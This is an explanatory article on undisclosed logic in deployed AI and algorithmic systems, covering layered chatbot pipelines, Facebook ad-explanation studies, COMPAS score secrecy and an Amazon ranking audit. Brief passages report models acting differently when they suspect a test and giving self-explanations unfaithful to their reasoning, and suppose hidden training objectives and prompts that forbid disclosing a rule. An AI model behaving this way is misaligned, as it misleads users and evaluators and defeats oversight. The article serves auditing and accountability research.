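# Hidden Behaviour and Undisclosed Logic in Deployed AI Systems: What Company Explanations Leave Out

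## What can be hidden in an AI system, and who can look

Companies that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems explain them to the public through on-screen notices, technical documents, answers to journalists' questions and sometimes source code. Outsiders often have little else to go on, because the systems run on the companies' own computers. A hidden behaviour is something a deployed system does, to the people who use it or the people it judges, that these explanations leave out or get wrong. Hidden behaviours can be deliberate or accidental, and not all of them do harm.

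In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a chatbot to decide on loan applications, and the system contains an undisclosed rule to refuse anyone who lives in a particular postal district. When a woman from that district applies, the chatbot refuses her and gives low income as the reason. She cannot tell from what she sees on the screen whether that is the real reason or, if it isn't, which part of the system produced the refusal.

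### The layers of a deployed system

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a modern AI system is usually a pipeline that combines several models with data sources, infrastructure and later decision steps. A chatbot request passes through roughly six layers, though the order varies between products and some safeguards act at more than one point.

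The outermost layer is the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) repeats an example from Anthropic, in which the company's programming tool Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Some definitions are broader than others. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts everything except the model, including the rules that pick a model for each subtask, while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a layer between the model and its environment that turns the model's output into constrained actions. On either definition, the harness controls what the model sees. The bank's harness could use ordinary code to look up the applicant's postal district and delete her salary from the form before the model reads it. The model would then refuse her for lack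 of income, and examining the model would not reveal why the income was missing.

A rule can also be hidden in the system prompt, the instructions that the operator gives a model before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. The bank could write its rule there in one sentence and add a second forbidding the model to mention it. Some companies publish their prompts, but a published prompt covers only the product it belongs to. The programmer Simon Willison noted in May 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts applied to its web and mobile apps and not to its API, the interface through which other companies' software queries the model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, but this promise does not bind a bank that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model.

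A safeguard classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and triggers a block, a switch of model or some other intervention. The company can withhold which topics trigger it, how sensitive it is, or the fact that it acted at all. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes classifiers that run on every user request and also review whatever else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a customer's program receives both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal as a "refusal", with a separate field that identifies the classifier. If the bank's classifier flagged the postal district as a fraud risk and the bank did not pass that field on, the woman would see only a refusal and could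 not tell from it that a classifier was responsible.

Routing decides which model answers. In a fallback, the system hands a request to a different, usually weaker, model. According to Anthropic's help page, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Switching without such a notice is model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one the user selected or paid for, or an altered version of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of outside audits, lists among the practical obstacles for evaluators that providers swap in weaker or compressed models at busy times without telling anyone. Outsiders have limited means of checking for such swaps. The bank could route applications from the unwanted district to a cheap model that approves almost nobody.

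Behaviour can also be hidden in the trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, so a behaviour that comes from training leaves no sentence or line of software to find. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that appeared nowhere in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training (Willison, 2026). Training could in principle also instil a hidden objective, a goal that the model does not state and that ordinary use does not show. The bank's model could learn to avoid the district without anyone intending it, if the bank trained it on the past decisions of loan officers who had done so.

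Ranking and business rules come last, acting on the model's answer before the user sees it. They set the order of search results, remove items or adjust a price, and they are often plain code. The bank's model might approve the woman's loan, and a short script might then overwrite the approval. OpenAI's Model Spec also includes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This is a statement of intent, which a reader of the answers cannot check directly.

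### Undisclosed, unseen, misdescribed or unknown

The woman who was refused cannot tell which of four situations she is in. The bank may not have disclosed the rule. It may have disclosed it where applicants will not look, as Anthropic did when it described certain limits on Claude Fable 5 in a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic also stated there that users would not see the limits operate. The bank may have described the rule wrongly, for instance by announcing that location plays no part in its decisions. Or it may not know the rule exists.

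An investigator has to prove different things in each of these four cases, though people often call them all "hidden". To show that a function is undisclosed, the investigator has to find it and then search what the company has published. If the company disclosed the function but users never saw the disclosure, the company can point to a document, and the dispute is over whether anyone could reasonably have found it. To show that a description is wrong, the investigator needs the text and the behaviour from the same date, because systems change and the writer may have honestly described an older version. If the company does not know about the behaviour, proving that it occurs does not establish intent. Developers admit that this last case is a real possibility. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, warns that Claude's behaviour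 might not always match them.

### What counts as an explanation

The notice to the user is the shortest explanation and the one most people see. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and someone else has to verify. System cards can also be hard to read correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with identical weights, one with extra safeguards and one without, so readers have to check which product each result describes. Anthropic amended that card twice in its first sixteen days.

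Companies also publish code or prompts, which are more exact than a card but cover only the parts they choose to release. They make press statements, which are quick and usually hard to check. A chatbot can also generate a description of itself when a user asks.

Any of these may be accurate in general and still fail to explain a particular decision. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an accurate explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". The bank's explanation can fail this test even if everything in it is true. The woman's income may really be low, while people across town with the same income get their loans.

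*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a single explanation cannot reveal whether a company is hiding some of the factors behind a decision. In the proof, the system's data about a person consists of factors the company is willing to admit using, x, and factors it wants to conceal, d. The real system uses both to reach the decision C(x, d). The company then makes up a second rule, C′, that uses only x and reaches the same decision for this one person, and it explains C′ instead. Such a rule always exists, because the decision is either yes or no and exactly half of all possible rules on x agree with the real decision about any one person. A woman refused a loan can confirm that the bank has her income right and that a rule against low incomes would exclude her, but she still can't tell whether the bank used her postal district.

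The chatbot's own account is the easiest to obtain and among the least reliable. Casper and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, write that language models' justifications for their decisions tend not to reflect their actual reasoning. Anthropic lets users ask Claude why it did something but blocks requests to repeat its internal reasoning word for word, to prevent rivals from copying the model. Users therefore get a newly written explanation instead of the original reasoning. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5's answers repeatedly included a request that researchers check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

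### Who can look, and how far

Checking a company's explanation of its AI system requires access to the system or to the people who run it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, which means that information about a system is available, from auditability, which means that outsiders can systematically assess the system against a standard. A company can therefore publish a great deal of information that outsiders are unable to verify.

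Black-box access lets someone only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as a view of the model's intermediate reasoning. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to system prompts, routing rules, logs, board minutes and interviews with staff.

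According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one of these two, and independent researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. This seems to overstate auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had conducted somewhat deeper tests before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also reports that outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, and proposes three access levels, ranging from black-box access with minimal information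 about the model to white-box access with comprehensive information.

Companies defend these limits by saying that openness would give away trade secrets, help people steal or misuse a model, and let applicants or spammers get round any rule they can read. Le Merrer and Trédan add fear of prosecution and bad press, motives that a company is less likely to volunteer. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a real risk but argue that confidentiality agreements and supervised inspection on the company's premises, both routine in other industries, would reduce the risk to about what employees already pose.

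Black-box access is weak, but it has one advantage over reading documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that repeated queries give concrete evidence about the actual system in use. Investigators of the bank would submit pairs of applications that differ only in postal district. Different decisions within a pair would show that something other than finances affected the outcome, but a chatbot's answers can vary between runs, so the investigators would have to repeat each pair.

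The number of pairs they need depends on how often the concealed factor changes the outcome. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers and swapped sensitive attributes between customers. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping sex and marital status alone changed 0.27%. If a share p of pairs gives conflicting answers, the chance that n pairs all miss the conflict is (1 − p)ⁿ, so 99% confidence takes about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second. (Le Merrer and Trédan print 160 and 2,555 for 99%, but those figures fit 99.9%.) A blanket rule against one district would show up much sooner, if somebody thought to vary the district. The bank could also block anyone who sent that many applications.

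Even a successful test would not show where the rule sits. Casper and colleagues stress that black-box access conceals which subsystems a product contains and does not allow testers to study an input or output filter separately. For the bank's chatbot the position would be roughly this:

| Where the rule sits | What paired applications show | What would locate the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Unequal treatment | Source code, and logs of what the model received |
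| System prompt | Unequal treatment; the model may also repeat the prompt | The full prompt as the live system sent it |
| Safeguard classifier | Unequal treatment that can pass for the model's own refusal | Separate tests of the classifier, and its logs |
| Routing | Unequal treatment, perhaps with a change in style | Routing rules, and a record of which model answered |
| Trained weights | Unequal treatment, unless the model reacts to the test | White-box study of the model, and its training data |
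| Business rules afterwards | Unequal treatment | Source code, and the model's answer before the rules changed it |

White-box access to the model would reveal the rule in only one of the six places it could be. An auditor who examined the weights and found nothing could truthfully clear the model while the harness kept deleting salaries.

The weights also raise a difficulty that the other layers mostly do not, because a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested (test awareness) and then behave differently. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always put it into words, so reading its answers would not have been enough to detect it.

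To settle whether the bank knew, an investigator needs emails, approval records, internal test results, or an employee willing to talk, because none of the technical evidence in the table would settle it.

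## Facebook's explanations of why a user sees an ad

Since 2014 Facebook has offered users a short explanation of each ad, behind a link labelled "Why am I seeing this?" or something similar. Outsiders can check these explanations because anyone can buy an ad. A researcher who buys one chooses which users are eligible to see it, and can compare that choice with the explanation Facebook gives those users. The woman in the bank example had no way to compare the bank's explanation with its real rule.

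*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes an earlier test, run from the user's side, of the page where Google lists the interests it has inferred about someone. The researchers controlled the browsing and called the page opaque if some browsing changed the ads but not the page. This method can expose an omission but doesn't reveal what the advertisers asked for.

### Ads bought to test the notice

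Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested Facebook's explanations by running ads themselves. They first wrote a browser extension that recorded each ad a volunteer saw on Facebook, together with its explanation. They recruited 35 volunteers, mainly through colleagues and relatives, and the extension collected 26,173 different ads. Because the researchers knew the targeting of other companies' ads only from Facebook's explanations, they also ran 135 campaigns aimed at the same volunteers. These ads were bland suggestions to take a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. To reach so few people, the researchers bid about three times the price Facebook suggested and narrowed the audience by city or with uploaded contact lists. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and these produced 254 explanations.

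A typical notice had two parts. The first gave "one reason" for the ad as fact, such as an interest in electronic music. The second added that there "may be other reasons" and listed an age range, a gender and a location. Andreou and colleagues called a notice incomplete if it left out attributes of the user that the advertiser had targeted. They called it misleading if the first part was true but the second included something the advertiser had never selected.

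The notices were incomplete whenever the researchers combined attributes. They ran 51 campaigns with two attributes and 28 with three, and no notice showed more than one, although every recipient had all of them. In 23 campaigns that paired attributes of the same type, all 52 notices showed the more common one. When the types differed, demographic attributes took precedence over interests, interests over uploaded contact lists, and contact lists over behaviours such as travel or use of a certain device. When the researchers excluded people with a particular attribute, the notice did not mention the exclusion.

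The misleading notices involved location. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, yet every notice suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near the user's location. Andreou and colleagues thought Facebook was filling an empty field automatically, not trying to deceive anyone.

One counterexample is enough to prove that the notices were sometimes incomplete, even though 35 acquaintances of the researchers are a poor sample of Facebook's users. The small sample matters more for the rule Facebook used to choose what to show, which the researchers said their results suggested but did not prove. The sample also does not show how often ordinary advertisers combined attributes in this way.

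### A common interest and a rare one

One pair of interests that Andreou and colleagues tested was video games, which Facebook attributed to 915 million people, and photography, which it attributed to 659 million. The notice mentioned only video games, the more common interest. Omitting photography is harmless, but the same rule could hide a sensitive attribute.

Suppose a clinic advertises treatment for gambling addiction to people interested in both gambling addiction and video games, and that 2 million people have the first interest. Under the rule the researchers inferred, Facebook would tell a recipient that the clinic wants to reach people interested in video games, based on activity such as liking pages or clicking on ads. That would be true, and the recipient may well remember liking a page about a game. But of the roughly 2 billion mobile users that Facebook's advertising tools reported,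 selecting for video games narrows the audience to a little under half, while selecting for gambling addiction narrows it to one person in a thousand.

This resembles Le Merrer and Trédan's trick, in which a company explains a decision using only the factors it is willing to admit. Facebook doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen, because an advertiser could exploit the rule by adding a very popular attribute to hide a sensitive one.

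Attributes bought from data brokers were harder still for users to discover. Data brokers collect records such as purchases and estimated income, and they supplied 45% of the predefined attributes that Facebook offered for targeting people in the United States. When Andreou and colleagues targeted ads using attributes from the broker Acxiom, the notice named Acxiom but not the attribute, so a user could not tell whether the data concerned her salary or her car.

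### The audience the algorithm chooses

A complete list of the advertiser's choices would still explain only who was eligible to see the ad. Facebook then runs an auction each time it has space to show a user an ad. The ad with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the advertiser's bid with Facebook's predictions of how the user will respond and its estimate of the ad's quality. Facebook's software therefore chooses which eligible users see the ad, and the notices that Andreou and colleagues studied did not cover this step.

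Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, measured how Facebook's software chose which of the targeted people saw an ad. They spent over $8,500 on ads and held the targeting constant, so any difference between the audiences reached had to arise after the advertiser's part was over. For the main test, they advertised eleven kinds of job, with five images for each, to the same people at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. Facebook reported the gender of the audience but not its race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to build an audience with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and inferred race from the region where Facebook showed the ad. They could not do this for about 10% of deliveries, which went to people outside the chosen regions.

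In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% women, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, and others reached one that was about 51% Black. Responding to a federal housing discrimination case, Facebook had claimed that the government had "no evidence" that ad delivery played any such role.

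Competition from other advertisers can also skew an audience. When Ali and colleagues varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% to under 45%, probably because women cost more to reach. But the job ads all faced the same competition, so competition cannot explain the differences between their audiences.

The researchers also tested whether the software had learned from early clicks. They made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the image data stayed in the file. Among all US adults, the invisible "male" pictures still drew a clearly more male audience than the invisible "female" ones, by a margin similar to the visible versions (roughly 58% men against 44%). People could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so the most likely explanation is that Facebook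 classified the pictures automatically and predicted who would want them.

Ali and colleagues studied only their own ads and could not say how skewed housing or job ads are in general. But their results show that a notice about targeting could accurately describe the advertiser's choices to a man who saw the lumber ad and still omit a prediction about men and lumber jobs. Facebook attaches its explanations to the ads it shows, so they cannot reach the people with the most reason to complain, such as the women to whom the software did not show the ad.

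### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case at the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the delivery algorithms for housing ads relied partly on race, sex and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under that law, and to change how it delivered housing ads. Because the parties settled, the allegations never went to trial.

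Meta built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group g, let E be the group's share of all ad views among eligible users over the previous 30 days, and D its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ Σ |E − D|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women but the ad gets 40% of its views from men and 60% from women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the mix of people who see the ad closer to that of the eligible audience. Under the targets in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), the variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. Meta also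 volunteered to apply the system to employment and credit ads, as Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*.

Guidehouse, an outside firm, checks whether Meta meets the targets. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five of Guidehouse's reports up to the end of 2024. The settlement requires Meta to provide any information needed to verify compliance, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the review was much narrower in practice. Meta proposed the reviewer, with the government's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from aggregate figures that Meta supplies and does not run test ads, so it can catch arithmetic mistakes but has little means of detecting false or faulty figures.

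Imana and colleagues also carried out the first independent test of the system, running the same ads with and without it. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. They pointed out that Meta could meet the targets by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users, because the targets count views rather than individuals. Meta does not tell advertisers how the system changes their bids or what that costs them.

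Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. A day earlier, a Meta help page saved by ConductAtlas (2026) still listed special categories for employment, housing and financial ads, but this is weak evidence on whether Meta still corrects the delivery of those ads.

The Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found sex discrimination in Meta's delivery of job ads (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). The campaign group Global Witness had earlier paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook, using gender-neutral wording and images, and found that Facebook showed the ads selectively by sex.

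### The notices in 2025 and 2026

The main settlement terms listed by the Justice Department included no change to what Meta tells users. Meta did add information about the role of machine learning to the notice in 2023. MediaPost's *Meta Opens Next Phase Of Ad Transparency* quotes Pedro Pavón, a privacy director at Meta, who wrote that outside experts had consistently asked for this.

The notice still exists. *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta’s Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025, updated 1 June 2026) announced a new panel in the same menu called "About this ad". The panel combines labels for AI-generated images with, where available, the names of those who paid for or benefit from the ad. These details do not explain why the ad reached a particular person.

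Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads, and that it would start notifying users by email and in its apps in October. This disclosed the new source of data in general terms, but a user who sees an ad for running shoes still needs the explanation for that ad to learn whether a chat with Meta AI prompted it.

*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) appears to be the latest test of the notices themselves. It used 3,868 ads collected from 201 people in early 2024. For 67% of the local ads, such as those for property or events in a particular town, the explanation contained only generic criteria, for example that the user was at least 18 and lived in the United States.

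Castleman and Korolova did not buy the ads, so they did not know the true targeting. They suspected Advantage+, a Meta tool that lets advertisers leave the choice of audience to Meta's AI. If they are right, many of these notices were accurate but told users almost nothing, because the advertiser had asked for adults in the United States and Meta's model had selected the ones who lived nearby. In 2018, Facebook was leaving out criteria that advertisers had chosen. With Advantage+, advertisers may choose few criteria, and researchers can no longer learn the real reason for an ad's delivery by buying it themselves, because Meta's model selects the audience.

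The same study tested Meta's promise that people who choose "See less" for a topic will get fewer ads about it. It found no statistically significant effect for parenting or weight control. Only 74 people used the control, so this is weak evidence that it does nothing. Among participants assigned to parenting, the share of parenting-related ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% for those who used the control and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% for those who did not.

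*Behind the Feed* (2026) surveyed 210 explanations, labels and controls on six social platforms. It found that they often made a platform's decisions easier to understand but gave users few ways to verify them. The survey recorded what the screens showed, so it could not determine whether the explanations were accurate.

### Reasons for short explanations

In a conference talk, Meta engineers Cai, Shenoy and Gupta said that ads are difficult to explain because the company's ad models use extremely complex data, make unintuitive connections between people's activity and ads, and feed into one another. The explanation also has to appear within one or two seconds, while the user is looking at the ad. Andreou and colleagues add that a full list of attributes might overwhelm people, and that a platform might regard its inference methods as intellectual property.

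These are good reasons for not describing the delivery model in full, but a much weaker defence of the 2018 notices, which left out some of the two or three attributes the advertiser had selected from a menu. Facebook already had the list, needed no model to interpret it and could have put the omitted attributes behind a second link. Even if there was room for only one attribute, Andreou and colleagues argue that a rare one would usually have been more informative than a common one.

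Facebook gave a different reason for leaving data brokers' attributes off its Ad Preferences page, where users can see what it has inferred about them. A representative said the omission was deliberate, because Facebook had not collected the data. But Facebook was still letting advertisers use that data to choose who would see their ads.

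## Secret scores: COMPAS and the Dun &amp; Bradstreet ruling

The researchers who tested Facebook's notices could buy ads and choose the targeting themselves. Scores that companies sell to courts and lenders are harder to test, because outsiders usually cannot submit invented people and see how they score. Outsiders can instead collect real people's scores and try to infer the formula, as American researchers did with COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. A person with a bad score can also try to compel the company to explain it. An Austrian woman spent years trying to do this after she was refused a phone contract because of her credit score.

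### What Northpointe disclosed about COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. A separate part identifies needs such as housing or treatment for substance abuse.

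Northpointe considered COMPAS a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It did publish a guide for practitioners, which explained that the risk scores depended largely on criminal history. The guide also printed a formula for the risk of violent reoffending, with the letter w in place of every weight. With the weights numbered, it reads:

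violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three items are subscales, which each condense several answers into one number. Northpointe named the questions behind each subscale but not the calculation. Critics have often said that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, the number of items on its questionnaire. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant calls this highly misleading, because most of the items concern needs and play no part in the risk score.

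### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks it scored. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

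Loomis appealed, arguing that secrecy prevented him from checking whether the score was accurate and so violated his constitutional right to due process. An expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said that officials gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each offender with others of the same sex.

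The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could challenge the scores themselves and check the 21 questions and answers in his report, one of which recorded 12 previous arrests. But it restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about race. In Loomis's case, the court found that the judge had given the score "little or no weight".

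The right to check the answers on a COMPAS form is of limited use if nobody knows how much each answer counts. The preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

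### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people as higher risk far more often than white people. It was also more likely to wrongly label white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says that the company was describing a different measure, the test's predictive values, meaning how often a high-risk or low-risk label proves correct. Both sides can be right if the two groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that COMPAS labels 600 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants high risk, and that 60% of those labelled high risk in each group reoffend. The high-risk label is then equally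 reliable for both groups. But if 500 of the Black defendants and 300 of the white defendants reoffend in total, 48% of the Black defendants who do not reoffend were labelled high risk (240 of 500), compared with 17% of the white defendants who do not reoffend (120 of 700).

ProPublica also fitted a statistical model to COMPAS scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score even after allowing for age, criminal history and sex. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, 2016) replied that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. Neither side could settle the matter by pointing to the formula, because it was secret.

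### Reconstructing the use of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula from the Florida records. They had data for only 11 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the violent recidivism score, and none of the answers about work and education.

They got round this by looking at the people with the lowest scores at each age. In Northpointe's formula, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. For someone arrested for the first time, the two ages are the same. If that person also has the least risky answer to everything else, the subscales add nothing and the formula shrinks to:

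lowest violent score at a given age = −(w₁ + w₂) × age

This is a straight line. On a plot of everyone's score against age, it should form the bottom edge of the cloud of points.

The bottom edge was bent, so Rudin and colleagues approximated it with four straight segments, fitted to 92 people with no known risk factor besides age. Each extra year lowered the violent score by 0.205 up to about age 22, by 0.070 from there to about 35, by 0.040 to about 48, and by 0.026 after that. These are raw scores, which the software later converts to a scale of one to ten. By this estimate, a first-time arrestee with no other risk factors scores −2.29 at age 20, −3.21 at 30, −3.75 at 40 and −4.17 at 50. Ageing from 20 to 30 lowers the score more than twice as much as ageing from 40 to 50, whereas the formula in the guide gives every decade the same effect.

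The argument assumes that, for most ages, the data include at least one person with the least risky value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal involvement, a subscale of the general score, but not for work and education. If no 20-year-old in Broward County had the best possible work record, the bottom edge would be too high at young ages, and a straight line could look bent.

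Northpointe's answer makes this less likely. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company as saying that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one, and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Transforming age would mean putting a curved function of age into the formula instead of age itself. In the quoted passages, Northpointe neither says outright that it did this nor defends the straight line. The software probably did not use the printed formula, although the exact curve remains an estimate.

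Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges and found surprisingly little connection between the scores and criminal history. When they recounted using arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern, so their wrong guess about this input may have hidden part of the formula.

Some individual scores also looked wrong. A man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. Rudin and colleagues suspected that someone had entered his record incorrectly or left part of it out, but they could not confirm this without the formula and the original form.

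In its reply, the company defended its secrecy by saying that every agency using COMPAS "already has full access" to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues objected that the person being scored did not have this access. They also quote Brandon Garrett, who commented on their study that a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. By March 2020, according to the same reply, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

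### Why many formulas fit the same scores

The age curve also undermined ProPublica's claim about race. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age bands, which fit the curve badly among young defendants, where it is steepest. The preprint gives the median age at assessment as 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so a model that handles age crudely can attribute part of the effect of youth to race.

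To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from each score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. Leaving out race increased the typical error by only 2% to 3%. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. Their data cannot rule out some dependence, since the models that included race did slightly better every time. That improvement could also have come from race acting as a proxy for the missing answers about jobs and education.

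More data of the same kind might not help. Suppose that everyone under 25 in the records is unemployed and everyone older has a job. A formula that adds two points for being under 25 then gives exactly the same scores as one that adds two points for being unemployed. Only the score of an unusual person, such as a 20-year-old with a job, could show which formula the company uses. The investigators of the hypothetical bank could invent such an applicant, but the researchers in Florida had even less than black-box access, because they could not choose the inputs and had to work with the people the county had already scored.

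A Rashomon set is a collection of models that fit the data about equally well, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) proposed reporting the full range of how much the models in such a set rely on a given variable. They looked for the models that relied most and least on race and sex among those that approximated the COMPAS violence score well. If the real formula resembles some model in the set, its reliance on race should lie within that range.

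*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) applied a similar method to 7,214 Broward County defendants and found good models that did not rely on race. Race tended to be important only in models where prior criminal history was not. These models predicted reoffending rather than COMPAS scores, so they are only indirect evidence about COMPAS. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) returned to the scores themselves. It examined how a set of well-fitting models, rather than a single one, explained the gap between a Black defendant and a white defendant whom ProPublica had contrasted.

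All this limits what a reconstruction can establish. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, a rule that mentions only race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would not be a faithful explanation, because the model does not use race.

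### A method that needs no stand-in model

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) try to deal with this problem in *Rule of Thumb*. They audited Amazon's proprietary product ranking rather than COMPAS. Using product listings collected from Amazon's site, they repeated an earlier investigation by the news organisation The Markup.

Auditors without access to a system often train a stand-in model to imitate it and then explain the stand-in. Rawal and colleagues trained five stand-ins for Amazon's ranking, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72. They explained the stand-ins with SHAP and LIME, two common methods that alter a model's inputs and measure how its output changes. In the stand-in that used The Markup's settings, the most important factor was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. In an equally accurate stand-in, the order of importance was different. Amazon could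 therefore dismiss either result by attributing it to the auditor's choice of model.

Their own method, also called Rule of Thumb, asks how much knowing one fact about a product improves a guess at the real system's output. It learns a number f for each fact and adds up the numbers for whichever facts are known:

output ≈ F(G + sum of f over the known facts)

G is the starting guess when nothing is known, and F converts the total into a prediction. During training, the method repeatedly hides random facts, so the sum must give a reasonable guess from any subset. The fact with the largest f, positive or negative, counts as the most important. When applied to Amazon, the method again found that being one of Amazon's own brands mattered most, but it also found that being sold by Amazon mattered, which the stand-ins had missed.

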